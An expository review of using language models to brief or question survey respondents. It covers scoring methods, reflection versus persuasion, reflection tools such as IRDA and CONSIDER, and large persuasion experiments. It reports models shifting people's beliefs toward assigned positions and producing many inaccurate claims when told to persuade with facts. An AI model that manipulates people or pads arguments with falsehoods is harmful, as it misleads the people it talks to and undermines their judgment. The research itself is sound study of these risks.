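# Language model briefings and dialogues before survey questions: reflection or persuasion?

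## What it means to put a language model before a survey question

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral and political questions, and researchers often want to know how closely those answers match what people think. They usually give an existing social science questionnaire to both people and the model, then calculate a score from the difference between their answers. This method assumes that the human answers are a good standard, but they may not be when people answer in a few seconds on a subject they have rarely thought about.

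Some researchers propose that a language model talk with respondents before they answer, so that they give more considered answers. An *aided answer* is a survey answer that a person gives after a briefing by, or a dialogue with, a language model. An *unaided answer* is one that a person gives without any contact with a language model in the study. But conversations with chatbots can also change what people believe. A respondent whose opinion changes after such a conversation may have thought harder, or may simply have adopted the view the model favored.

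### Scoring a model against a survey

The World Values Survey, which research teams have run across dozens of countries since 1981, has an item on euthanasia. Respondents say how far it can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In the data file that the World Values Survey (2024) released for the United States, with 2,596 respondents from 2017, 17.3% chose 1, 17.5% chose 5 and 10.8% chose 10. The average of the valid answers works out at 5.4. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Jordan, 83.7% chose 1 and the average is 1.5. (These are raw case counts, not population estimates, and serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic.)

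The simplest score compares averages. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the model's answer and the human average, and takes the mean over all items, so a lower score means a closer match. On the euthanasia item alone, a model whose answers average 7 would score 0.03 against the Americans and 0.37 against the Jordanians, so a score means little unless one knows which population the model is being compared with. Across all items, Libovický puts the distance between the American and British publics at 0.009 and that between Germany and Iran at 0.069.

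A model that always answered 5 would nearly match the American average, although fewer than one in five Americans chose 5. Many researchers therefore compare whole distributions of answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, builds the human distribution with the survey's demographic weights and converts the model's distance from it into a score between 0 and 1. The result depends on the choice of distance. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart two answers are on the scale, so confusing 9 with 10 adds little to the distance, whereas the Jensen–Shannon distance treats the options as unordered categories, as *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

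A third kind of score uses correlation. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) correlated models' ratings with country averages on the survey's 19 ethics items, and the best models reached about 0.90. The prompt, however, told the model to judge what is acceptable in a named country, which tests what it can report about other people's norms. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) separates this knowledge from the answer a model would give itself, and finds that the two differ. The comparisons below mostly use the model's own answers.

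These scores also depend heavily on how the model's answers are generated. Libovický compared the same small model with the same American data and got 0.022 or 0.188, depending on whether the software sampled the model's answers or always took the most probable next word. That gap is larger than the distance between Germany and Iran.

### Why a first answer may be a poor standard

People's own answers also vary. Most surveys that collect moral preferences for AI ask each question only once, so they cannot show whether the same person would answer differently on another day. Boerstler and colleagues criticize this practice in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same pairs in several sessions over up to two weeks. On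 average, people changed their answer to an identical pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Carelessness cannot fully explain these changes, because people who took longer over their choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which come from further thought or new information, from arbitrary ones, which come from tiredness or wandering attention. They admit that the two cannot be told apart from a record of choices. A developer trying to match a model to human judgment would presumably want it to follow the legitimate changes and ignore the arbitrary ones.

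A *reflective judgment* is meant to supply that better target. It is the answer a person gives after considering the relevant facts, reasons and alternatives, rather than a first reaction. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls held that moral theory should start from considered judgments. Among other conditions, he required that the judge have nothing personal to gain or fear from the verdict, look carefully into the facts, give everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side, and feel certain of the result. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges reach it in similar cases at other times and places. Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and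 theory. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot falls far short of that, but it may still be better than not reflecting at all.

There are two reasons for caution about the target itself. First, unaided survey answers describe the public as it is, while aided answers describe what it might think if everybody had the conversation. (Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with balanced materials and experts, make the same trade-off.) Second, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on research holding that people facing an unfamiliar question construct a preference on the spot rather than recall one. This supports guided reflection, as Blair and colleagues argue. But if people form their answer during the conversation, there is no earlier opinion to check it against, and whoever leads the conversation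 has more room to shape the result.

### Informing, questioning and arguing

A respondent may be inclined to answer 3 on the euthanasia item because she worries that old people would feel pressured to die. A model could do quite different things before she answers.

In a *briefing*, the model gives the respondent information or arguments before the question. Before a question about euthanasia, for example, it might explain what the word covers, how euthanasia differs from stopping treatment, what safeguards a law might contain, and what supporters and opponents claim. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a possible stage of this kind, in which people put factual questions to a model and the model offers other perspectives. The stage is meant to work without coercion, manipulation or overreliance on the AI.

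The model could question her in a *Socratic dialogue*, where it mainly asks for reasons and tests them, and does not state a view. The instructions printed in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) are a fair example. The model may ask once for the main reason behind a view, and should then stop collecting reasons for the same side. It can ask how something would work in practice, step by step, so that the person notices what she knows and what she is assuming. For the woman who answers 3, that means asking how the pressure on old people would arise, and from whom. The model then invites her to think through how someone with a different view would reason.

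The model could also argue with her. In a *directed conversation*, the researchers tell the model to argue for or hold a set position, such as that euthanasia is usually justifiable, and it picks facts and reasons to fit. In an *undirected conversation*, the model discusses the issue without being given a side. It may still have a *lean*, which is the direction its statements on an issue tend to take when nobody has given it a side.

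These categories overlap. The questioning instructions just described also allow the model to introduce an opposing viewpoint, which is already a small briefing. A briefing can in turn argue for one side through selection alone, as when a model tells our respondent only about safeguards or only about abuses. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a comparison group static information cards instead of a chatbot, and chose the cards to make one option look better than the other.

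### Telling reflection from persuasion

Writers on manipulation usually distinguish it from other influence by the quality of the means used. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Within it they distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons that the person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The distinction matters ethically, but it does not settle whether an aided answer is a good standard for scoring a model, and a different distinction is more useful for that purpose.

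*Reflection* changes a person's answer through reasons they would endorse if they saw the whole process, including any instructions the model had. The result should not depend on which competent model led the reflection. *Persuasion* moves answers toward the model's own position or one it was given.

A case of honest advocacy shows why reflection needs both of its conditions. Suppose a model instructed to defend euthanasia tells a respondent something true and relevant about safeguards, and she moves from 3 to 6. She later sees the instructions and still thinks the reason is a good one. If she had happened to get a model arguing the other side, she might have heard something equally true about abuses and moved to 2. She would endorse her reasons in either case, but her answer would depend on which model she got. A good argument can prompt reflection and persuade at the same time, and most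 real conversations probably involve some of each.

Researchers can measure how much respondents' answers depend on the model by randomly assigning respondents to models with opposite instructions or different leans, then comparing the answers. Trying to distinguish reflection from persuasion by what happens in a respondent's mind is not promising. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) observes that nobody has a clear account of what counts as bypassing rational deliberation, and adds that a model's messages can be manipulative without any intent to manipulate.

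Suppose Americans' average answer to a question about euthanasia starts at 5.4. The average is 6.4 after a conversation with a model arguing for euthanasia and 4.8 after one with a model arguing against it, so the shifts are +1.0 and −0.6. Half their difference, 0.8 points, is movement toward the side the model argued. Half their sum, 0.2 points, is movement in the same direction whichever side the model took, and only this part could be reflection. This interpretation assumes that the models argued both sides equally well, but a model may argue less well for the side it leans against.

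Agreement between models is weaker evidence of reflection than it seems, because different models may share the same bias. If they do, swapping one for another won't change respondents' answers, even if the models persuaded them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) cite earlier work in *DeliberationBench* which found that political biases are highly correlated across models. They also warn that a chatbot and a group discussion may shift opinions in the same direction through different mechanisms. The swap test can therefore show persuasion more convincingly than it can show reflection.

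Researchers need to check separately whether a respondent endorses her new answer. They can reveal the model's instructions, let her review the conversation, and ask the question again. If she returns to her earlier answer once she knows what the model was doing, the new one did not rest on reasons she endorses. Keeping the new answer is encouraging but not conclusive, since *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* points out that the most effective manipulation works on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgment is changing.

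A briefing can change a model's score. The *briefing model* talks to respondents, and the *scored model* is the one whose answers researchers then compare with the respondents' answers. The two may be the same model. If a briefing raised the American average on euthanasia by one point, the distance for the model that averages 7 would fall from 0.03 to about 0.005 without any change in the model. Rawls recognized the general problem long before chatbots existed, noting that one cannot honestly test a principle against judgments that people reached by applying it. Scoring a model against human answers that the same or a similar model influenced is *circular scoring*.

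### Measuring a change in answers

Nearly all the relevant experiments ask participants for a rating before and after the conversation. The difference between the two ratings proves little on its own, because people's answers change even without a conversation. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to the conversation under study or to a control group, and subtract the control group's average change from the treated group's. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance and in what happens to them during the study.

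The control determines which effects the subtraction removes. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the control group chatted with the same models about travel. This *control conversation* removes the effect of answering twice and the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. The second mattered because half of their topics concerned chatbots. The remaining difference is the effect of discussing the issue, whether through new facts, argument or extra minutes of thought. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read information cards, so subtracting its results leaves a narrower effect, closer to what conversation adds to reading.

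Many studies use a scale from 0 to 100 and report changes in percentage points. An average change of ten points can mean that every participant moved by ten points, or that one in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest did not move, so the average alone does not show how many people changed their minds. One step on the ten-step euthanasia item corresponds to about 11 points on such a scale.

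To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. The result is a *standardised effect size*, commonly Cohen's *d*. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. This convention can mislead because the same shift gives a larger *d* when answers vary less. A one-step shift gives a *d* of 0.33 in the American euthanasia data, where the standard deviation is 3.0, but about 0.65 for the Jordanian answers, where it is 1.5.

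*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by less extreme ones. If a study recruited only the 450 Americans who answered 1, some of them would have chosen it because of a passing mood or a misreading. Nobody can go below 1, so any change when they are asked again raises the average. Without a control group, this rise would look like an effect of the chatbot. A randomised control group of people who also started at 1 would show the same rise, so subtracting the control group's change from the chatbot group's would remove it.

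*Demand effects*, which arise when participants give the answers they think the researcher wants, are harder to remove. A travel control does not cancel them, because someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot defending euthanasia can guess the purpose of the second rating, while someone who talked about travel cannot. The swap test does not help either, because participants who want to oblige will follow whichever side their model took, which looks exactly like persuasion. One partial remedy, used by Akbulut and colleagues, is to follow the second rating with tasks that have real consequences, including a commitment of money, where a merely polite change of mind should be less likely to show. Another is to ask again days or weeks later, when the pressure to please has faded. The share of the immediate change that remains at that follow-up is its *persistence*. If a shift of ten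 points has shrunk to six after a month, its persistence is 60%. High persistence is evidence against politeness but not against persuasion, since a belief planted by a one-sided advocate can last as long as one a person worked out for herself.

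## Proposals and small trials of model-led reflection

Several groups have proposed using a language model to help people work out their views before anyone records them. Most of the working systems come from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want. Their designers wanted better descriptions of people's values for training AI and were not trying to improve surveys. Philosophers have proposed similar tools to improve people's moral reasoning.

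### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

Blair and colleagues built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) to learn what one person means by a value such as respect. IRDA produces a *reward model*, a program that returns 1 if an AI agent's behaviour fits the person's values and 0 if it does not. Developers use these outputs to train the agent. They usually build a single reward model from many people's feedback, which can drown out minority views, so Blair and colleagues wanted a separate model for each person.

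In their first study, the agent moved around a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and garbage. It shared the grid with three other agents, and each of the four owned one quarter as its orchard. Participants judged whether the agent behaved respectfully.

To start the dialogue, the software sorts a large pool of recorded behaviour into clusters of similar episodes and shows the user the most typical episode from each, so that a few examples cover a wide range. The user writes one to three sentences on whether the agent acted respectfully in each episode, and why. A language model then receives these comments with a text version of the episodes, generates a guess about which features the user's judgments rest on, and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the same system,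 gives a simplified example. The model's message is that the user seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and that she could also consider whether it helps pick up garbage or steals apples. The user replies whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter. If her idea of respect has changed, she can comment on the first examples again.

The software then asks the user about uncertain cases. The language model, with the whole conversation in its prompt, labels a second pool of episodes. For each one it produces a probability *p* that the behaviour is respectful and a probability *q* that it is disrespectful, and its uncertainty is 1 − |*p* − *q*|. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The software shows the user the most uncertain episode, adds her explanation to the conversation, and repeats the step until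 the uncertainty falls below a threshold. The finished reward model is the language model with that conversation in its prompt.

Blair and colleagues tested the system on 30 people at the University of Waterloo. The 21 participants in the orchard study spent about 16 minutes on the dialogue. The nine in the second study spent about 18 minutes on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of scenarios in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve and will harm somebody either way. After the dialogue, all participants in each study labelled the same 50 scenarios. The researchers used 30 of these to train conventional neural networks for comparison and the other 20 to test how well each method predicted a participant's labels. Blair and colleagues state that IRDA ran on GPT-3.5, but in their 2024 account, which has identical results for the orchard study, they name GPT-4 Turbo as the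 model for the step that suggests features. Both models are now several generations old.

IRDA's main rival was a language model that received the same person's comments on examples but not the reflective exchange.

| Method | Respect in the orchard (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective exchange | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
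| Neural network trained on all participants' labels | 48% | 77% |

The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful episodes, for which guessing gives 50%. The reported gain of 9–12% is the difference between the first two rows, in percentage points. In the orchard study, its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 13 points, which is reasonably firm for so few people. In the car study, the interval runs from 4 to 27 points, with a p-value of .05, and nine participants are too few to support a strong conclusion. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 labels per person also predicted people's choices in the car study much better than IRDA, which used six examples. The dialogue's advantage is that it needs few labels, and this advantage is greatest where people disagree so much that pooling their answers does not help.

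Participants labelled the test scenarios only after the dialogue, which matters more than the size of the gain for anyone looking for a better human standard. Neither account of the system reports labels from people who had not used it, or labels that participants gave beforehand, so every label in both studies is an aided answer. The rival method does not supply unaided labels, because no separate group used it. Blair and colleagues (2024) explain that participants used only the full system, and that the researchers built the rival from comments written before the reflective exchange.

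That leaves two explanations for the gain. Suppose a participant first says that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The model suggests garbage collection as a further feature, she agrees, and she later labels agents that ignore the garbage as disrespectful. A reward model given the whole conversation will predict those labels better than one given only her first comments. This will happen if the dialogue helped her express a concern she already had but forgot to mention, and also if she got the idea from the model. In the second case, the dialogue helped create the view used to test it, which is a small instance of circular scoring.

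Both probably happened. From interviews after the labelling, Blair and colleagues found that the suggested features "actively shaped participants' respect definitions", and they list five participants, out of 21, who revised their ideas after seeing the alternatives. At least one other kept her original view. Seven of the 21 went back to comment on the first examples again. In the car study only one of nine did so, yet IRDA still beat its rival. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection helps people communicate even opinions that do not change, which is plausible but rests on the weaker of the two studies.

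The dialogue did not make everybody agree. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. Fleiss' kappa for their labels was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement might have been lower before the dialogue. Participants took less than 14 minutes on average to label the 50 orchard scenarios, so a control group could have labelled them without a dialogue in little time.

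### Interviews that draw out preferences and values

A larger and earlier experiment did include people who had no contact with a model. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model questions users about a task before attempting it for them. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, deciding which email addresses are valid, and judging when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes. Depending on the group, it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then answered test questions, and GPT-4 used the transcript or the paragraph to predict their answers.

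The interviews gave better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that rewarded speed. In the bread task the groups were too small to establish an advantage. Users also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. The interview may have made their answers better considered, or it may have changed them. To check for a change, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers to each test question between people the model had questioned and people who had written a paragraph, and they saw no shift.

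This is the closest these trials come to comparing aided and unaided answers, and it counts in favour of the method. But the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each group had only 20 to 30 people per task. With 25 paragraph writers and 75 people who had talked to the model, the shares saying yes to a question that divides people evenly would have to differ by more than 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Shifts in opposite directions among different people would also cancel out in a group's share. One strength of the comparison is that writing a paragraph also makes people think, so any difference between the groups would have come from the model rather than from reflection in general.

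Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use a different kind of interview to build a *moral graph*, which they propose as a target for training language models. They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, one of which asked for advice about abortion. A chatbot asks each participant what an AI should take into account when it responds. If she offers a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asks about a meaningful choice she has made and what she paid attention to in making it. It keeps asking until it can write a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of the things she attends to, leaving out those that matter to her only as means to an end.

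Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in a given situation. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it against something else. These comparisons link the cards into a graph that ranks the wisest values highest. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to a vote because values can improve as people understand more, and an average would discard what they had learned.

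Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank highest. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. These results are evidence that people endorsed their answers, but they do not show whether a different interviewer would have led the same person to a different card.

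The card's format also affects what is recorded. One card relevant to conservative views of abortion is about whether the AI can help a person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A religious participant might sincerely endorse that, but the record would still omit her belief that abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues intend something like this, since they want to get behind ideological slogans, and they argue that people find it harder to claim a value they have never acted on than to repeat a rousing speech. This approach may be sensible for training an AI to give advice, but in a survey on whether abortion is justifiable, it would remove the answer the researchers wanted.

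### A Socratic assistant and an artificial opponent

Philosophers reached similar designs from a debate about *moral enhancement*, the use of technology to make people morally better. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects to most earlier proposals because they bypass a person's own reasoning. These include drugs that increase altruism and machines that decide for people or nudge them toward a choice. Even when an adviser bases its advice on a user's stated values, she can only accept or reject the result. She does not need to understand how her values led to the advice, so she learns little from it.

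Lara's alternative, SocrAI, is a conversational program that would never recommend a moral position. The user would propose a tentative answer to a moral question, and the program would ask questions to test whether she has her facts right, uses her concepts precisely, argues logically and knows what the main ethical theories hold on the subject. It would also help her imagine how other people affected by the decision think and feel, if necessary through virtual reality. She would then defend or revise her answer, and with practice should come to reason better without help. Lara did not build the program. In 2021, he suggested GPT-3 and an IBM system that debated with humans as possible components, but warned that developers would have to redirect both because they were designed to be convincing.

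The proposal requires the designer to stay neutral about which moral conclusions are right, though the designer may build in standards of good reasoning. Lara considers the objection that such an assistant could only train people to argue cleverly, because without any substantive value nobody could say that a user had improved. He replies that consistency, precision and factual accuracy rule out many positions, but accepts that several incompatible ones will remain.

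That answers the charge of emptiness better than it secures neutrality, because somebody has to decide which ethical theories count as the main ones. Lara also holds that moral judgments need an impersonal point of view that gives everyone's interests equal consideration, which a person who puts family or divine command first would see as a moral position. Some of his precautions would be useful in any survey, such as avoiding a human-like appearance and letting the user stop at any time to ask where a piece of information came from. But a user who knows the source of a fact still doesn't know why the assistant raised that fact and not another. Lara expects people to find the assistant's remarks more reliable than a human teacher's. He counts this as an advantage because it would move them to act on their conclusions, but the same trust would make any bias they didn't notice more effective.

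CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, has the model disagree with the user instead of staying neutral. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to help people engage with issues such as abortion, immigration and war, on which opponents may have no middle ground. The design follows John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that an opposing view is worth hearing even if it is wrong, because answering it helps people understand their own view better. The prototype succeeds if users become clearer about their values, whether or not they move toward the other side.

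The interaction has five stages, which separate copies of the Llama-3 model handle:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. The model asks for her core belief, the reasons behind it and how strongly she holds it, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.
3. Another copy writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with its own values, claims and non-negotiable commitments. Fixing the profile in advance should stop the opponent from drifting toward the user's own wording as they talk.
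4. A further copy argues from that profile. It also asks the user questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. The software analyses the transcript and shows her where the two positions agreed, where they differed and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet measured its effects on users. One risk they describe is belief offloading, in which people come to rely on the system to form or revise their moral beliefs. They see this risk mainly in the second stage, where a user may adopt the model's phrasing of her view as her own. Asking her to confirm the summary only partly guards against this. They also worry that the opponents may come from a narrow range of moral outlooks, and that some users will become more entrenched in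 their views or try to win.

A tool like this, used before a survey question, would always argue against the respondent's first position. If it persuaded people at all, it would pull high answers down and low answers up, shrinking the distribution toward the middle. In Jordan, where most respondents reject euthanasia outright, nearly everyone would hear the case for it, so persuasion would mostly raise average acceptance, however fairly the model argued. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that a person who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, or may have given way to social influence, tiredness or deference to an apparent authority, and that researchers cannot tell which from the scale alone.

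### Choosing the considerations

The argument for all these tools starts from the fact that people's first answers can be incomplete. One participant in the experiment by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. If people misstate their own rules about email addresses, they may also misstate their views on euthanasia. A model can present counterexamples to everyone in a large sample at little cost. People may also consider an opposing view more readily when no other person is present to judge them, which is part of the reasoning behind CONSIDER.

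The objection is that choosing which considerations to raise already influences people. In one of the interviews about stealing bread, GPT-4 asked how the participant viewed the role of "societal systems and structures" in making someone feel compelled to steal. The question is neutral, but it draws attention to society's share of the blame. An equally fair question about the baker's livelihood would have drawn attention elsewhere. The influence can also start before the user says anything. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), the model chose and ranked the ten features it would ask about for a news recommendation system.

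*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) argues that researchers should replace persuasion with joint inquiry, in which a person and a model reason together toward a decision. Joint inquiry removes the goal of winning the argument, but the model still influences the person by supplying many of the reasons.

Recent evidence supports the objection. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed dilemmas with a model whose instructions named no values and barred it from advocating any, recommending an action or settling the question. People's value priorities still shifted temporarily toward a personal focus. Earlier research found that asking people to reflect can by itself change the priorities they report, so measuring the model's effect requires a comparison with people who reflect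 without one.

Anything that prompts thought brings up some issues and not others, so the objection does not show that model-led reflection is worse than the alternatives. A questionnaire covers only certain issues, and a person thinking alone starts from whatever comes to mind. For a human standard, the important thing is how much the answers depend on the selection, which a version of the swap test could measure. In IRDA, for instance, the software could suggest garbage collection to half the participants and apple theft to the other half.

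No published benchmark of model values appears to use human answers collected after a model briefing. The tests by Blair and colleagues and by Li and colleagues come closest, since they score how well a model predicts an individual's aided answers. Comparisons built on the World Values Survey test whether a model's own answers match a population's, but they use unaided answers. Anyone who wanted to replace these with aided answers would need to collect both kinds from comparable groups to see what the briefing had changed.

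## Experiments in which the chatbot argues for a set position

Most of the evidence on how chatbots change people's answers comes from experiments in which the chatbot argues for a set position. Although nobody would deliberately design a survey briefing to be one-sided, these experiments give the best available estimate of how much a short conversation can change an answer and how much of that change lasts. They are large and have control groups, and some followed people for months.

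### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. They told the remaining participants that they would be talking to an AI, and randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or a neutral topic. For participants assigned to discuss the theory, the researchers gave the model their reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the statement again.

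In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed their theory than in the control group (Cohen's *d* = 1.15). It fell by 21% of its starting level in the first group and 1% in the control group. The second experiment was larger and asked about conspiracy theories in a slightly different way. The difference was 12.3 points (*d* = 0.79), with falls of 19% and 3%. Regression to the mean, which is expected when people are selected for high ratings, explains little of the effect, because belief fell only slightly in the control groups.

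Most participants did not abandon their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed it ended with a belief rating below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Still, belief in 15 conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered fell by about 3 points.

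Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and their belief had not measurably moved back at either point. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, and people who regretted changing their minds might have been more likely to stay away. Even if everyone who did not complete it had returned to their original rating, the estimated effect would still be 12.7 points.

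These figures come from the original article. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about it, a notice that warns readers of a problem while the editors investigate. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. On 29 September 2026, the researchers deposited corrected data in the Dryad repository as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The abstract there now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original. It still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect was present after two months.

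It is unclear whether *Science* has issued its own formal correction, so for now the claim that the findings stand rests mainly on the researchers' reanalysis. The claim also has some independent support from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

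The model could draw on decades of published rebuttals to well-known conspiracy theories. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, in New Atlas, describes a later experiment that removed that advantage. The researchers recruited 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, in each case soon after the event. Conversations with Google's Gemini models lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. When little was known about an event, the chatbot relied less on facts. It warned against jumping to conclusions and asked participants to examine their own evidence, which is closer to a Socratic dialogue. The smaller effect in this experiment suggests that facts account for much of the effect in the earlier one, although the models and participants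 also differed.

### The part of the conversation that changes beliefs

*Just the facts* tests this more directly, with 1,297 participants, GPT-4 and eight versions of the debunking conversation. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, and when the model kept its explanations short. It also persisted when the model supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the model tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

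That result is good evidence against demand effects. If people had lowered their ratings to be polite, they should also have done so in the version without evidence, since its purpose was just as easy to guess. But if the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in that version or moderate differences among the others.

Two of the other versions matter for surveys. In one, participants were told the model's aim at the start, and their answers still changed. This is a weak check on whether they endorse their new answers, because they did not learn the aim afterwards. In the other, which is close to a briefing, the model offered only information, and answers still changed. A model can therefore change answers just by supplying facts on one side, without persuasive language, and a briefing carries the same risk.

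Participants do not seem to change their beliefs out of deference to AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Dolan reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025) that this made no difference to the change in belief. But Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people with more trust in generative AI, and among people with more trust in institutions. People have to believe a fact before it can weaken their belief in a theory, and few participants could have checked the facts they were given in eight minutes. Some trust in the source is probably necessary even when people are persuaded by the argument.

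### Arguing about policy

The evidence usually supports a model that argues against a conspiracy theory, but informed people disagree about policy questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which stance to defend, and drew the stances from a politically balanced set covering 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and took nine minutes.

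Under the average set of conditions, answers moved 9.4 points toward the stance the model defended. Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved people about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so most of the persuasion on policy does not require dialogue. Dialogue mattered more in the conspiracy experiments. In the study of recent events, the chatbot was about five to seven times as effective as a sheet of 15 sourced facts. A believer usually has particular evidence in mind, which a general fact sheet may never mention.

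Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving answers by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

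Tailoring the arguments to the participant contributed little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. The comparison may understate the value of tailoring, because even a model given no information about a participant in advance can respond to what they write.

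The researchers also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The instruction to provide facts lowered accuracy. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combination the researchers could identify, the estimated effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

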